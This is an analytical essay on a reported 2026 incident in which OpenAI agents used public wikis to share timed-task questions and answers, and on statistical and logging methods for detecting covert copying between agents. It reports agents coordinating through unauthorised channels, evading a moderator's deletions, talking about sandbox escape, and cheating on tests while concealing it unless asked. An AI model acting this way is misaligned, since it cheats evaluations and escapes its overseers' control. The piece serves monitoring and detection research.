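Four independent researchers made the episode public on 4 September 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to look up figures on the web. Each agent received a series of related questions, usually five. In one case, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then waited about 43 minutes for the next. During the wait it could search the web, but it did not know what the next question would be. Once that question arrived, it had little more than a minute to answer.

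Many agents received the same series of questions at about the same time, but some were further along than others. An agent on the fourth question could post the earlier questions and its answers, and an agent still on the second could use them to prepare.

OpenAI intended the agents only to read the web, but they gained the ability to edit several wikis. Most of the activity was on DSEwiki, a programming wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Their first posts there, on 24 May, were mainly lists of useful links. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, when the agents began to address one another directly, and stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first appeared on 21 June, so Von Arx and colleagues believe that the company found out and intervened.

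Published counts of the agents' activity differ. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts, while Nolan reported more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts for DSEwiki alone, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The data that Von Arx and colleagues released contain 14,591 saved edits from four wikis, including a few by people. The counts may differ partly because they cover different sites. The sites also did not save every edit, and DSEwiki guarantees a permanent copy only of edits longer than 64 characters.

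OpenAI responded on 5 September in a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites. It called this misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and said it was similar to cases it had already reported. It also said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

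Nolan pointed out that the statement left out what OpenAI had known and when. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters report that officials had known for weeks and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged one. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

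### What the agents could see

Textual critics seldom know which books a scribe had at hand, but anyone can use the wikis' public release to reconstruct an agent's exposure, meaning what it could have read before it wrote. The release contains the full text of each page after every edit, along with the time, the username and the lines added. An agent could look for other agents' messages in only two places, the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits to the whole wiki. There was no directory of pages, and 88 percent of pages had no link from any other page.

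The agents also had no memory of earlier runs, and half of the names were active for two hours or less, about the length of one run. But pages remained readable long after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so an agent that joined late could still learn from agents whose runs had ended. When activity ended on 22 June, the moderator had permanently removed only 292 of 4,024 pages.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* to study how agents chose a page, a name and a way of writing. They excluded accounts belonging to people, which left 3,099 names, and focused on the 1,201 that had written at least once on a page about the timed questions. Many of the others belonged to a group that posted links on the evening of 18 June. Including them did not change the main conclusions.

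In all three decisions, the chance that an agent chose an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. A page with a fifth of the last 100 entries in the list of edits attracted about a fifth of the choices among the listed pages. A page's visibility at that moment mattered much more than how many agents had already written on it.

The agents built their names from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones, and 94 percent of the pieces had appeared in an earlier name. If six of the last thirty names contained "Scout", a new agent had about a 20 percent chance of using it.

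Such copying would weaken the names as evidence of the agents' origin. About half of the accounts, or more than a thousand, had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan. If newcomers copied pieces of names from one another, a few early agents could have been responsible for most of these references. OpenAI's acknowledgement that the agents were its own is much better evidence.

Some of the fashions in names may also have come from the task. "Scout" and "OECD" were popular on 20 June, and De Marzo and colleagues suggest that nothing distinguished the popular pieces except that an agent had used them first. But the OECD, an international economic organisation, was one of the sources of the questions, so agents with questions about its data might have chosen that name without seeing it on the wiki.

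### Seventeen pairs of competing forms

The agents' wording provides the most direct test of copied variants. De Marzo and colleagues began with 32 pairs of interchangeable forms and kept the 17 in which both forms had enough uses on enough pages. They sorted these into two pairs of names that they believe the agents coined on the wiki, seven pairs of near-synonyms that a model could easily produce by itself, and eight pairs that reflect habits of typography or style.

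For each pair, they looked at the first time a name used either form and compared the form chosen with those already on the page. The slope shows how closely the choices followed the page. A slope of 1 means that the chance of writing a form rises in step with its share of the page, and a slope of 0 means that the two are unrelated.

They also estimated two floors for each pair. A floor is the chance that an agent writes one form when it can see only the other. For example, agents that saw only "#4" for the fourth question in a series still wrote "R4" 5 percent of the time. The last column of this table shows the sum of each pair's two floors, averaged over the class.

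| Class | Pairs | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coined names | 2 | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typographic habits | 8 | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The sums are more informative than the slopes. De Marzo and colleagues fitted one line to all the pairs in a class, and such a line can be steep even if nobody copies. Suppose that agents choose the first form 90 percent of the time in one pair and 10 percent of the time in another, whatever the page contains. Existing pages will show roughly these shares, and newcomers will match them because they have the same preferences. With ten earlier uses on each page, the slope across the two pairs would be about 0.95.

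The floors avoid this problem because De Marzo and colleagues estimated them separately for each pair. If agents ignored the page and chose the first form 90 percent of the time, the floors would be 0.9 for that form and 0.1 for the other, which sum to 1. The sum would be 0 if every agent used whichever form was in view. The observed averages of 0.09 to 0.28 are much closer to complete copying than to none.

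### From floors to likelihood ratios

The equation that De Marzo and colleagues fitted gives the chance that an agent writes form A. Here ρ (rho) is A's share of the forms in view, and μA and μB are the floors of A and its rival B:

```
P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ
```

The chance of A is 1 − μB when an agent has seen only A (ρ = 1) and μA when it has seen only B (ρ = 0). Dividing the first by the second gives how many times more likely A is in the first case. The floors below are illustrative, but their sums match the averages for coined names and typographic habits.

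| Floors of A and B | Chance of A after seeing only A | Chance of A after seeing only B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.04 | 96% | 5% | about 19 |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 86% | 14% | about 6 |

The floor is the base rate in this comparison, meaning how often the form appears when the agent has had no chance to copy it from the page. Coined names have lower floors, so they are stronger evidence. An investigator could combine several forms to work out which of two pages an agent had read. If the three choices are independent, one coined name and two typographic habits would give a ratio of about 700 (19.2 × 6.1 × 6.1). The choices may not be independent, because an agent that writes one word in capitals probably does the same with others.

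But a ratio of 19 is evidence only about which form an agent saw, not about whether it had any contact at all. An agent that has seen only "#4" is unlikely to write "R4" partly because it is copying "#4". An isolated agent has nothing to copy, so it could write "R4" much more often than the floor suggests.

Suppose an agent copies the form in view with probability c and otherwise follows its own habit, writing A with probability p. After seeing only B, it writes A with probability (1 − c) × p. This floor is lower than p, the base rate an investigator would need. With floors of 0.05 for A and 0.04 for B, c is 0.91 and p is 0.05/0.09, or 56 percent. The likelihood ratio for having seen A, compared with having seen neither form, is then 0.96/0.56, only about 1.7.

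That calculation assumes that an isolated agent would use one of the two forms. The agent might write "round 4" or "the fourth question", and De Marzo and colleagues counted only edits that contained one form of the pair more often than the other. If isolated agents wrote "R4" in one run out of a hundred, finding it would give a ratio of about 91. If they wrote it in half of the runs, the ratio would be about 1.9. The wiki record contains no isolated agents, so it cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, but control runs on the same task could.

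Even on the wiki, a single shared form was fairly weak evidence that two agents had written on the same page. Two uses on the same page had the same form more often than two uses on different pages, but by an average of only 19 percentage points. The same forms were common on many pages, partly because they spread from one page to another through the list of recent edits.

### Other reasons to match the page

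The record shows what text was in view, but agents could have edited a page without reading all of it, and they could have seen the same form on another page. De Marzo and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence about exposure, not attention. An agent that saw only "#4" on one page might also have written "R4" because it had just seen "R4" elsewhere, so part of the floor may come from copying rather than habit.

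A common source could produce the same pattern. De Marzo and colleagues regard "R4" as a name coined on the wiki, but the public data do not include the agents' prompts, and the questions may already have been labeled R1 to R5. If every prompt used "R4", agents could have written it whatever was on the page. However, the low floor of 5 percent suggests that any such influence was weak.

It would be more misleading if some prompts had used "R4" and others "#4". Agents with the same task tended to write on the same pages, so some pages would have filled with one form and some with the other even if no agent had read another's messages. The slope would have been close to 1 and the floors close to 0. Comparing pages about the same task could test this explanation. If it is right, agents with identical prompts should have used the same form on all of those pages.

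Some agents changed their wording during the task. De Marzo and colleagues looked at cases where earlier edits under a name had used a different form from the majority on the page now being edited. The new edit followed the page 77 percent of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the coined names and typographic habits. These switches are harder to explain by the prompt, because an agent's prompt normally stays the same during a run and would not make the agent switch to whichever word another page used.

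Another comparison tested whether newcomers matched the page or the wiki as a whole. In 348 first uses, most of the earlier uses on the page had one form while most of the last thirty uses across the wiki had the other. Newcomers used the page's more common form in 72 percent of these cases. A habit shared by all the agents cannot explain that result, because it would have favoured the same form on every page, but prompts that differed from task to task could still explain it.

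The number of names is not a reliable count of agents either. An agent could change its name, and several agents could use the same generic one. If an agent returned to its own page under a new name, it would probably use the same forms as before and appear to have copied them from another agent, which would make copying look stronger. De Marzo and colleagues argue instead that counting a renamed agent as a newcomer can only make copying look weaker. A name that seemed to switch forms might have belonged to two agents with different habits.

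Despite these objections, copying remains the best explanation for much of the pattern. The agents had an obvious reason to read the pages, which contained answers they needed, and many replied to one another. The effect of any single form remains uncertain, and the estimated floors are not safe to use as base rates in another investigation.

### The "zz" prefix

Agents on the wiki resembled another group of OpenAI agents in a stranger way. On 19 June, an agent noticed that DSEwiki's moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so the moderator would reach it later.

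In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board inside OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes several of their messages, including one that begins with "zzASK" and another that begins with "zzURGENT".

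In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the wiki explains where the July prefix came from. Von Arx and colleagues think the agents on the wiki were probably a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Both views could be correct, since separate groups can inherit the same habit without exchanging messages.

The prefix could have reached the July agents in several ways. One agent might have read a surviving wiki page, or a message that repeated the page's contents. Half of the pages the moderator deleted had stayed up about fifteen days or longer, so some from late June may still have been online when the July board opened on the 8th.

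Both groups could also have picked up the "zz" prefix from an earlier source. According to Von Arx and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began communicating through an internal system on 12 May, before any of them had successfully edited DSEwiki. METR also notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents were already using "zz" there, it did not originate on the wiki page of 19 June. Training could even have built the prefix into the model's weights, so that later agents used it without reading any earlier message.

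But the agents could easily have invented the "zz" prefix twice. On the July board, the listing apparently ran in reverse alphabetical order, so a name beginning with "zz" appeared near the top, where other agents would see it first. On the wiki, a similar name made a page last longer. Both tricks depend only on Z being the last letter of the alphabet. People also use "zz" to move a file to the end of a list, and the models could have learned that from ordinary training text.

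Because the prefix was useful, separate groups could have arrived at it independently, just as sharks and dolphins each evolved a torpedo shape. Suppose that 30 percent of isolated groups with such a listing would put a Z in front of their messages, and that a group that had learned the trick from the wiki would do so with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.3, or 3, which is weak evidence of inheritance. If the prefix had been useless on the July board and only one isolated group in a thousand would have chosen it, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.001, or 900. These figures are invented, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on whether the prefix was useful.

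The details of the prefix do not help much in telling whether agents copied it or invented it. The wiki page had three capital Zs, and the messages that METR quotes have two lowercase ones. An agent that copied the prefix could have shortened it, and one that invented it could have chosen any number of Zs.

To separate some of these explanations, researchers could give fresh groups of agents an empty message board that lists names in reverse alphabetical order and count how many groups adopt the prefix. They could then repeat the test with a board sorted by date, where a Z brings no advantage. If agents still wrote "zz" there, a habit from training would be a likely cause. Testing a model trained before May 2026 could show whether the habit was older than the message boards.

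The July agents' records might provide more direct evidence. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and the first agent to use "zz" may have written down why it chose the prefix. Reasoning about the order of the listing would suggest that the agent came up with the prefix itself, while a reference to an earlier board would suggest that it got the prefix from there. Until someone identifies that first use and its cause, the prefix is a good reason to look for a connection between the two groups but doesn't prove there was one.

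### How investigators found the sites

The agents' choice of a meeting place raises the same question as their choice of a prefix. Thousands of names appeared on an almost unused wiki. Somebody might have told the agents where to go, but the agents might also have chosen the same place without communicating, as people can when one place is the obvious choice. Economists call such a place a focal point, or a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. Two agents with the same weights should be especially good at guessing what the other will find obvious.

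The way investigators found the sites supports this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that they located some of the message boards by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for them if it went rogue, and then following up its answers. Von Arx and colleagues give a somewhat different account in their report, which Willison quotes. They asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what kinds of software agents might be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second wiki program it named was the one DSEwiki uses.

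If a model can help predict where agents will meet, the agents may not have needed a message to meet there. Kimi's answer is particularly useful because Kimi comes from another company and does not share OpenAI's weights. Agents converged similarly in the traffic experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where nearly all of them chose the same road after receiving the same tip.

However, a shared preference for one type of software does not explain why the agents converged on one wiki. Many sites use the same program, and Kimi's list shows only that this program is a fairly obvious choice. An investigator would have to ask the question many times, without mentioning wikis, and count how often the answer was DSEwiki itself. If it rarely came up, something else would have to explain why the agents concentrated on that site.

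Willison suggests that training may have provided a common source. If agents did better at the task after finding the wiki, training could have reinforced the steps that led them there, and later agents could have started with some knowledge in their weights of where to look. This would not explain the first visit, and it remains a guess because Von Arx and colleagues do not know whether the agents were in training or only being tested.

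After the report appeared, volunteers searched for other sites with a method closer to that of the textual critics. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers have found probable agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are only a few posts, much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers have not linked most of the sites to any company.

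If a long and unusual name appears on two sites, the same agent may have visited both, or a second agent may have copied the name. A name made from "Research" and "Helper" is much weaker evidence of either, because the same model might produce it again. The volunteers' searches were a good way to find sites worth examining, but matching names alone cannot establish who wrote on those sites or whether the writers were in contact.

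Outside researchers found the original sharing by searching the open web, as Stan (2026) emphasises in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. Nobody found it by comparing the agents' answers and noticing the same unlikely mistakes. The researchers could read messages in which agents asked for answers, supplied them and discussed how to help one another, which are direct evidence of communication. The statistics on wording came afterwards.

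The wiki is therefore a test of how agents adopt variants they can see, and it does not show that shared errors can expose a hidden channel. The public data contain the answers agents posted but not the ones they submitted. Many of the posted answers were presumably correct figures from official statistics, which isolated agents could also have found. Comparing submitted answers would have been most useful where an agent had posted a wrong figure, such as one for the wrong year, and later agents with the same question had submitted it too. Even then, an investigator would need control runs to learn how often agents picked the wrong year on their own.

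The time each answer took might have been more revealing than its content. An agent that had prepared with another agent's notes could answer a difficult question within seconds, while an isolated agent might need most of the minute allowed. Even a correct answer could arrive too quickly for the agent to have looked it up.

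## What a monitoring setup would have to record

An organisation that runs its own agents can keep the prompts, submitted answers and control runs that are missing from the public German wiki data. Each assumption used to infer copying from shared errors requires a particular kind of record.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Complete outputs, including drafts and calculations | An error that B copied and later corrected disappears, and so does the faulty calculation that produced it |
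| The time of every step, from one clock | Nobody can tell which agent had a figure first |
| Exposure, meaning all the text that reached each agent and where it came from | Nobody can rule out a common source or show that B could have seen A's work |
| Authorised channels, with the dates of any changes | Open copying can look covert, and covert copying open |
| Exact versions of the model, prompt and tools | Control runs may measure the base rates of a different agent |
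| Isolated control runs, with evidence that they were isolated | A common error can pass for a rare one |
| The test itself, fixed before anyone compares the outputs | The investigator can pick the variants that happen to match |

### Outputs and exposure

A final result seldom shows how an agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a software fault. The agent may have understood the problem, or it may have found the finished repair in the project's version history. The paper therefore recommends logging everything the agent received, every step it took and what it finally submitted. It also warns that reconstructing what an agent saw can be hard, because the task, the surrounding software and the company hosting the model may each add instructions.

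The simplest approach is to save the exact text of every call to the model, because the inputs contain everything the agent could have read during the task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it, and assumes that model providers keep such logs. Each log entry holds the input and output of one call, along with the time, session and account. To look for copying, an investigator would also need to know which file, page or message each passage came from.

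Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to notice a problem and investigate it. Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that outside researchers did not notice the wiki edits of May and June until late August. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to investigate by then.

Even a perfect exposure log shows only that B received A's figure, not that B used it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between what software records automatically, what a reviewer infers afterwards and what the agent itself declares. Software can record that B opened a file, but a reviewer has to infer whether B's output depended on it. That B opened the file before producing the output does not establish this. An agent's own account is the weakest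 evidence, because an agent may cite a passage it did not use or fail to mention one it did.

Programmers have tools that follow data through ordinary software, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that these do not transfer directly to agents, which summarise and rewrite what they read. A more direct test is to restart B many times from the moment before it read A's file, with the file present in only half of the runs. If the wrong figure appears equally often with and without the file, B probably did not depend on A for it. This test is possible only if the organisation has kept the same model, prompt and web pages.

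### Protecting the log and the test

An agent that works on the machine where its log is stored may be able to change the log, even by accident. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, avoided this by using a program outside the agents' reach to record every tool use and add a digital signature, which reveals any later change. In a scripted demonstration, editing the agent's own copy of the log hid two actions from an automated reader, but the signed copy still contained them. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the monitoring systems they reviewed. Without it, an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

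Ghosh also ran each agent in an environment without a network connection, while the host computer counted any attempts to connect. Similar counts could provide evidence that control runs were isolated. The record lacked the model's reasoning, which the provider leaves out by default. An organisation that wants to know why an agent chose a figure would have to arrange to receive whatever reasoning the provider makes available.

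Telling agents that they are being recorded can change what they do. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks under its normal instructions, but on only 6 when the instructions included the sentence "This session is recorded." Control runs should therefore include the same notice as the runs under investigation. A notice may also reduce copying, which is welcome in ordinary use but would lead a study to underestimate how often agents copy without one.

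The test also needs to be protected from changes by the investigator. Before each study, Ghosh registered a hash of the rules, prompts and code. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The software would not start a run if the hashes no longer matched. Several of Ghosh's predictions failed, and the paper reports them as failures.

Without such a commitment, an investigator can underestimate the probability of a coincidence. Suppose A's output contains 40 unusual variants, each with a base rate of 5 percent, and B shares two of them. An investigator who notices those two and ignores the rest might put the probability of a coincidence at 0.05², or 1 in 400. But the probability that an agent with no contact with A shares at least two of the 40 is 60 percent.

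Control runs also only estimate base rates, and the estimates may not hold for other material. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that some companies add to text their models write. The researchers adjusted a version of Google's SynthID detector on web text to flag 1 percent of text without a watermark. On Python code without a watermark, it flagged more than a third on average. Base rates from control runs on a slightly different task could be wrong in the same way. Planted variants avoid much of this problem because the investigator draws them at random and can calculate the probability of a chance match.

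### Invented towns and telephone subscribers

Publishers have long put false entries in maps and reference works to catch copiers. Some maps contain invented "trap streets", and the 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included a biography of an invented person. In the 1920s, two American mapmakers invented the hamlet of Agloe, New York, and made its name from their initials. Someone later built a shop there and called it the Agloe General Store, after the name on the map. From then on, another mapmaker could have learned the name by visiting the place, so finding it on a rival map was much weaker evidence of copying.

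Invented entries also appear in the US Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone directories in Kansas. Rural, a local telephone company, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist wanted them for a directory covering a much larger area, but Rural refused to license them. Feist used them anyway, after removing those outside its area and hiring staff to check the remaining 4,935.

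Feist's directory had 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious subscribers that Rural had inserted to detect copying. The other 1,305 were weaker evidence, because accurate entries can match without copying. Nobody could have found the four invented subscribers by going door to door. They had also got past Feist's checks, as an inconspicuous error gets past a careful copyist.

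The court had no doubt that Feist had copied, but it ruled that Feist had not infringed Rural's copyright. Copyright protects only original work. Rural had not created the names, towns and telephone numbers, which were facts, and listing them alphabetically was not original. The fictitious entries helped show where Feist's listings came from, but not whether Feist was entitled to use them. For agents, whether one was entitled to use another's information depends on the list of authorised channels.

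### Marked text for language models

Researchers use similar marks to find out what a language model trained on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in a document for this purpose. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, put one in every task. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that look for signs of a document only after training, when the signal may be very weak.

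*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why choosing such a mark at random makes it good evidence. To show that a company trained a model on a document, the document's owner needs to know how the model would have behaved without it. Nobody outside the company can train that second model. But if the owner added a random nine-digit number to the document before publishing it, the owner can compare it with the alternatives by ranking all possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gives each. If the model's training did not depend on the real number, that number has at most a 1 percent chance of ranking in the top 1 percent.

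A mark loses this advantage if other people repeat it. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the alternatives, because so many other pages mention it. The general store created the same problem for Agloe. The paper therefore recommends a random-looking string that only an automated program is likely to read.

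Random draws also remove the need to understand how the model works. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves that its test's false-alarm rate holds for any model and any method of generating text, as long as the text does not depend on the secret key. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026), the owner ranks the real key among unused keys. The real key would rank first among 1,000 keys by chance only 1 time in 1,000.

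These methods concern training, but planted details can also reveal what a model reads during a task. *ContextLeak* (2025) measured leaks from a model's context by inserting 64 random hexadecimal digits or a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west." Chocron and colleagues placed reference codes and other random identifiers in messages and web pages, then searched model logs for them. When nobody deliberately filtered the text, the search recovered every code in their test conversations.

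### Five private details for each of 1,000 agents

An organisation could use the same idea to look for copying among its own agents. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents and gives each one five private details. For an agent compiling unemployment rates, these could include a four-digit project number, a four-digit telephone extension and a contact's name that combines one of 100 first names with one of 100 surnames. A program draws each detail separately and at random from 10,000 equally likely options.

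The investigator then searches B's output for A's five details and flags the pair if at least two appear. If B's output does not depend on A's details, each one matches with a probability of 1 in 10,000. There are ten ways to choose two details out of five, so:

```
P(two or more matches)   ≈  10 × (1/10,000)²  =  1 in 10 million

Expected false alarms    ≈  1,000 × 999 × (1 in 10 million)  ≈  0.1
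```

There are 999,000 comparisons because finding A's details in B's output and finding B's details in A's output are separate questions. With 0.1 false alarms expected, at most about one such experiment in ten will have any. Requiring more matches makes false alarms rarer but misses more copying:

| Matches needed | Expected false alarms | Copying agents detected if c = 0.5 | Copying agents detected if c = 0.1 |
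|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 500 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 50% | 0.9% |

If copying agents adopt only a tenth of what they see, the organisation can plant more details. If it plants twenty and requires three matches, it would detect 32 percent of copying agents and expect about 0.001 false alarms, but twenty irrelevant details add a lot of clutter to a task.

The calculation does not require B to choose numbers at random. B may have a favourite number, but whichever one it writes, the chance that the program drew the same number for A is still 1 in 10,000. Nor does it matter that agents with identical weights make similar choices. The necessary assumptions concern the draw and the search:

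- **B cannot work out A's details from its own context.** If the organisation numbers its projects in order, an agent with number 4018 can easily guess that 4017 belongs to another.
- **The options are equally likely.** Suppose the organisation asks a language model to invent the details, and A's detail and B's own guess then coincide 1 percent of the time. The expected number of false alarms rises from 0.1 to about 980.
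- **B's output contains only one candidate for each detail.** If a long report contains 20 different numbers that could each match a given detail, and the same is true of the other four, the expected number of false alarms is about 40.
- **No common source contains the details.** If all the agents can open the file that lists them, a match says nothing about contact with A.

The investigator can test the assumption about candidates by generating many spare sets of five details that no agent received and searching B's output for those too. If the spare sets match more often than the formula predicts, the formula underestimates how often chance matches occur in that output. The search needs no new runs of the model, so checking a million spare sets may take less compute than a few hundred control runs.

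An unlucky draw can still cause false alarms. Dao and colleagues point out that a watermark detector with an average false-alarm rate of 1 percent might never give a false alarm with nine secret keys out of ten, yet flag 10 percent of innocent texts with the tenth. A company that uses one key for everything could have drawn the tenth. Similarly, if A's project number happened to be 2025, nearly every agent compiling figures for that year would match it, and a single further coincidence would produce a flag. The organisation should remove years and other common numbers from the options before the draw, and draw new details for every experiment.

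### What a match shows and what it misses

A match on several planted details shows where the information started, which shared errors usually do not. If B's output contains the project number and contact person given only to A, the information started on A's side, even if B submitted its output first.

The match does not show whether the information passed directly or through an intermediary. Putting the details in different places can narrow the possibilities. If some are in A's prompt and others are only in files that A receives an hour later, and B has several from the files, a leaked prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

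The design misses copying that leaves out the details. For example, an agent that takes only an unemployment rate from A's table does not need to copy the name of A's contact person. To know which column of the detection table applies, the organisation has to measure c by showing A's work to fresh copies of B.

Searching B's inputs as well as its outputs would catch some of what the design misses. If A's project number appears in text that B received, B was exposed to A's material even if B never repeated the number. Inputs are usually much longer than outputs and contain more numbers that could match by chance, so this search needs longer project numbers.

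Software may also remove details before the text reaches the model, by stripping parts of a web page or by replacing earlier messages with a summary when an agent's history is long. When Chocron and colleagues used a language model to extract the content of web pages, text in each of the eight best placements they report still reached the agent's model more than 60 percent of the time. An exact search would find nothing in the remaining cases.

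### Objections to planting details

If A's instructions contain a false detail, such as an invented household count, A may use it in a calculation and report a wrong result. The organisation can avoid this by choosing details that are arbitrary but not false, such as a project number it has assigned. A small trial with and without the details would show whether they affect the agents' scores. The people who use the results should also have a list of the details, so that no detail ends up in a published report as a fact.

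An agent can leave out harmless details without losing anything. Details that matter to the work are more likely to survive copying but also more likely to do damage. For most purposes, it is probably safer to plant more harmless details and accept that a smaller share of them will be copied.

Agents may also notice the details. A string of 64 random digits stands out, as does a statement that the sun rises in the west. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) found that plausible invented facts survived training data filtering better than more conspicuous marks, and an ordinary-looking project number might have a similar advantage within a task. If agents notice a detail and omit it, the test will miss more copying but will not produce more false alarms.

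Logging costs money and can expose private information. All five steps of Ghosh's research cost $317.75 in model use, but the tasks were short programming problems. Agents that work for days would cost much more to rerun. Complete logs may include customers' messages or medical records. Chocron and colleagues propose a search that takes place inside the company that holds the logs, covers only a narrow period and reveals no unrelated conversations to whoever requested it. They also withheld the raw logs from one of their experiments because some contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data.

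Finally, one leaked page can look like widespread contact between agents. Suppose a faulty backup puts A's prompt on a public website, where 50 other agents find it. All 50 may then have A's details, although none has read anything A wrote. They would share A's details but not one another's, which suggests a single source. But the pattern would be the same if A had posted the page, so the investigator has to find out who created it and when.

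### From a flag to a decision

A flag is a reason to investigate, starting with cheap checks that might clear the agents.

| Step | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Preserve the logs and read the matching passages | Whether the software found a real match |
| Search prompts, tools and saved pages for the shared details | Whether there was a common source |
| Rerun B in isolation | Whether B produces the details without contact |
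| Find where the details first entered B's inputs | Which file, page or message contained them |
| Restart B without that passage | Whether B's output depended on it |
| Check the list of authorised channels | Whether the copying was open or covert |
| Read the agents' messages | Whether they had a shared aim |

Reading the passages comes first because automated rules make simple mistakes. One of Ghosh's early rules flagged an honest agent because it had named a variable "nc", which is also the name of a networking program.

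Isolated reruns are especially informative for planted details. An ordinary error may require hundreds of control runs, but there is only about a 1 in 500 chance that any of twenty isolated runs will produce a particular random detail. If one does, the investigator has probably overlooked a shared source.

Asking the agents what they did is also worthwhile. Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 runs in which an agent had cheated, and every report explained how the agent had cheated. In the 52 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had not mentioned the cheating until Ghosh asked. An agent's answer is unverified, so the investigator should use it to decide where to look in the logs.

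The organisation's response can become more serious as the evidence improves. After a confirmed match, it can set B's score aside and close a suspicious folder, since both steps are easy to reverse. It should wait until the logs show a route before disqualifying an agent or accusing its developer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar precaution in PaperBench, a test for AI agents, which searches logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the runs it finds for review and disqualification. Chocron and colleagues also want a review before anyone acts on a match.

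The statistics alone can be less conclusive than they look. Suppose an investigator expects one case of copying among the 999,000 ordered pairs of agents, and copying agents adopt half of what they see. If B has exactly two of A's five details, the likelihood ratio is about 3 million, but the odds of copying are only about 3 to 1. With three matching details, the odds rise to about 31,000 to 1.

Even that figure assumes that the organisation handled the details correctly. Someone might have pasted A's instructions into B's prompt by mistake. If such mix-ups are as common as copying, all five details could match and the odds of copying would still be about even. More matches wouldn't help distinguish the two, but the log would show A's details in B's prompt from the start if there had been a mix-up.
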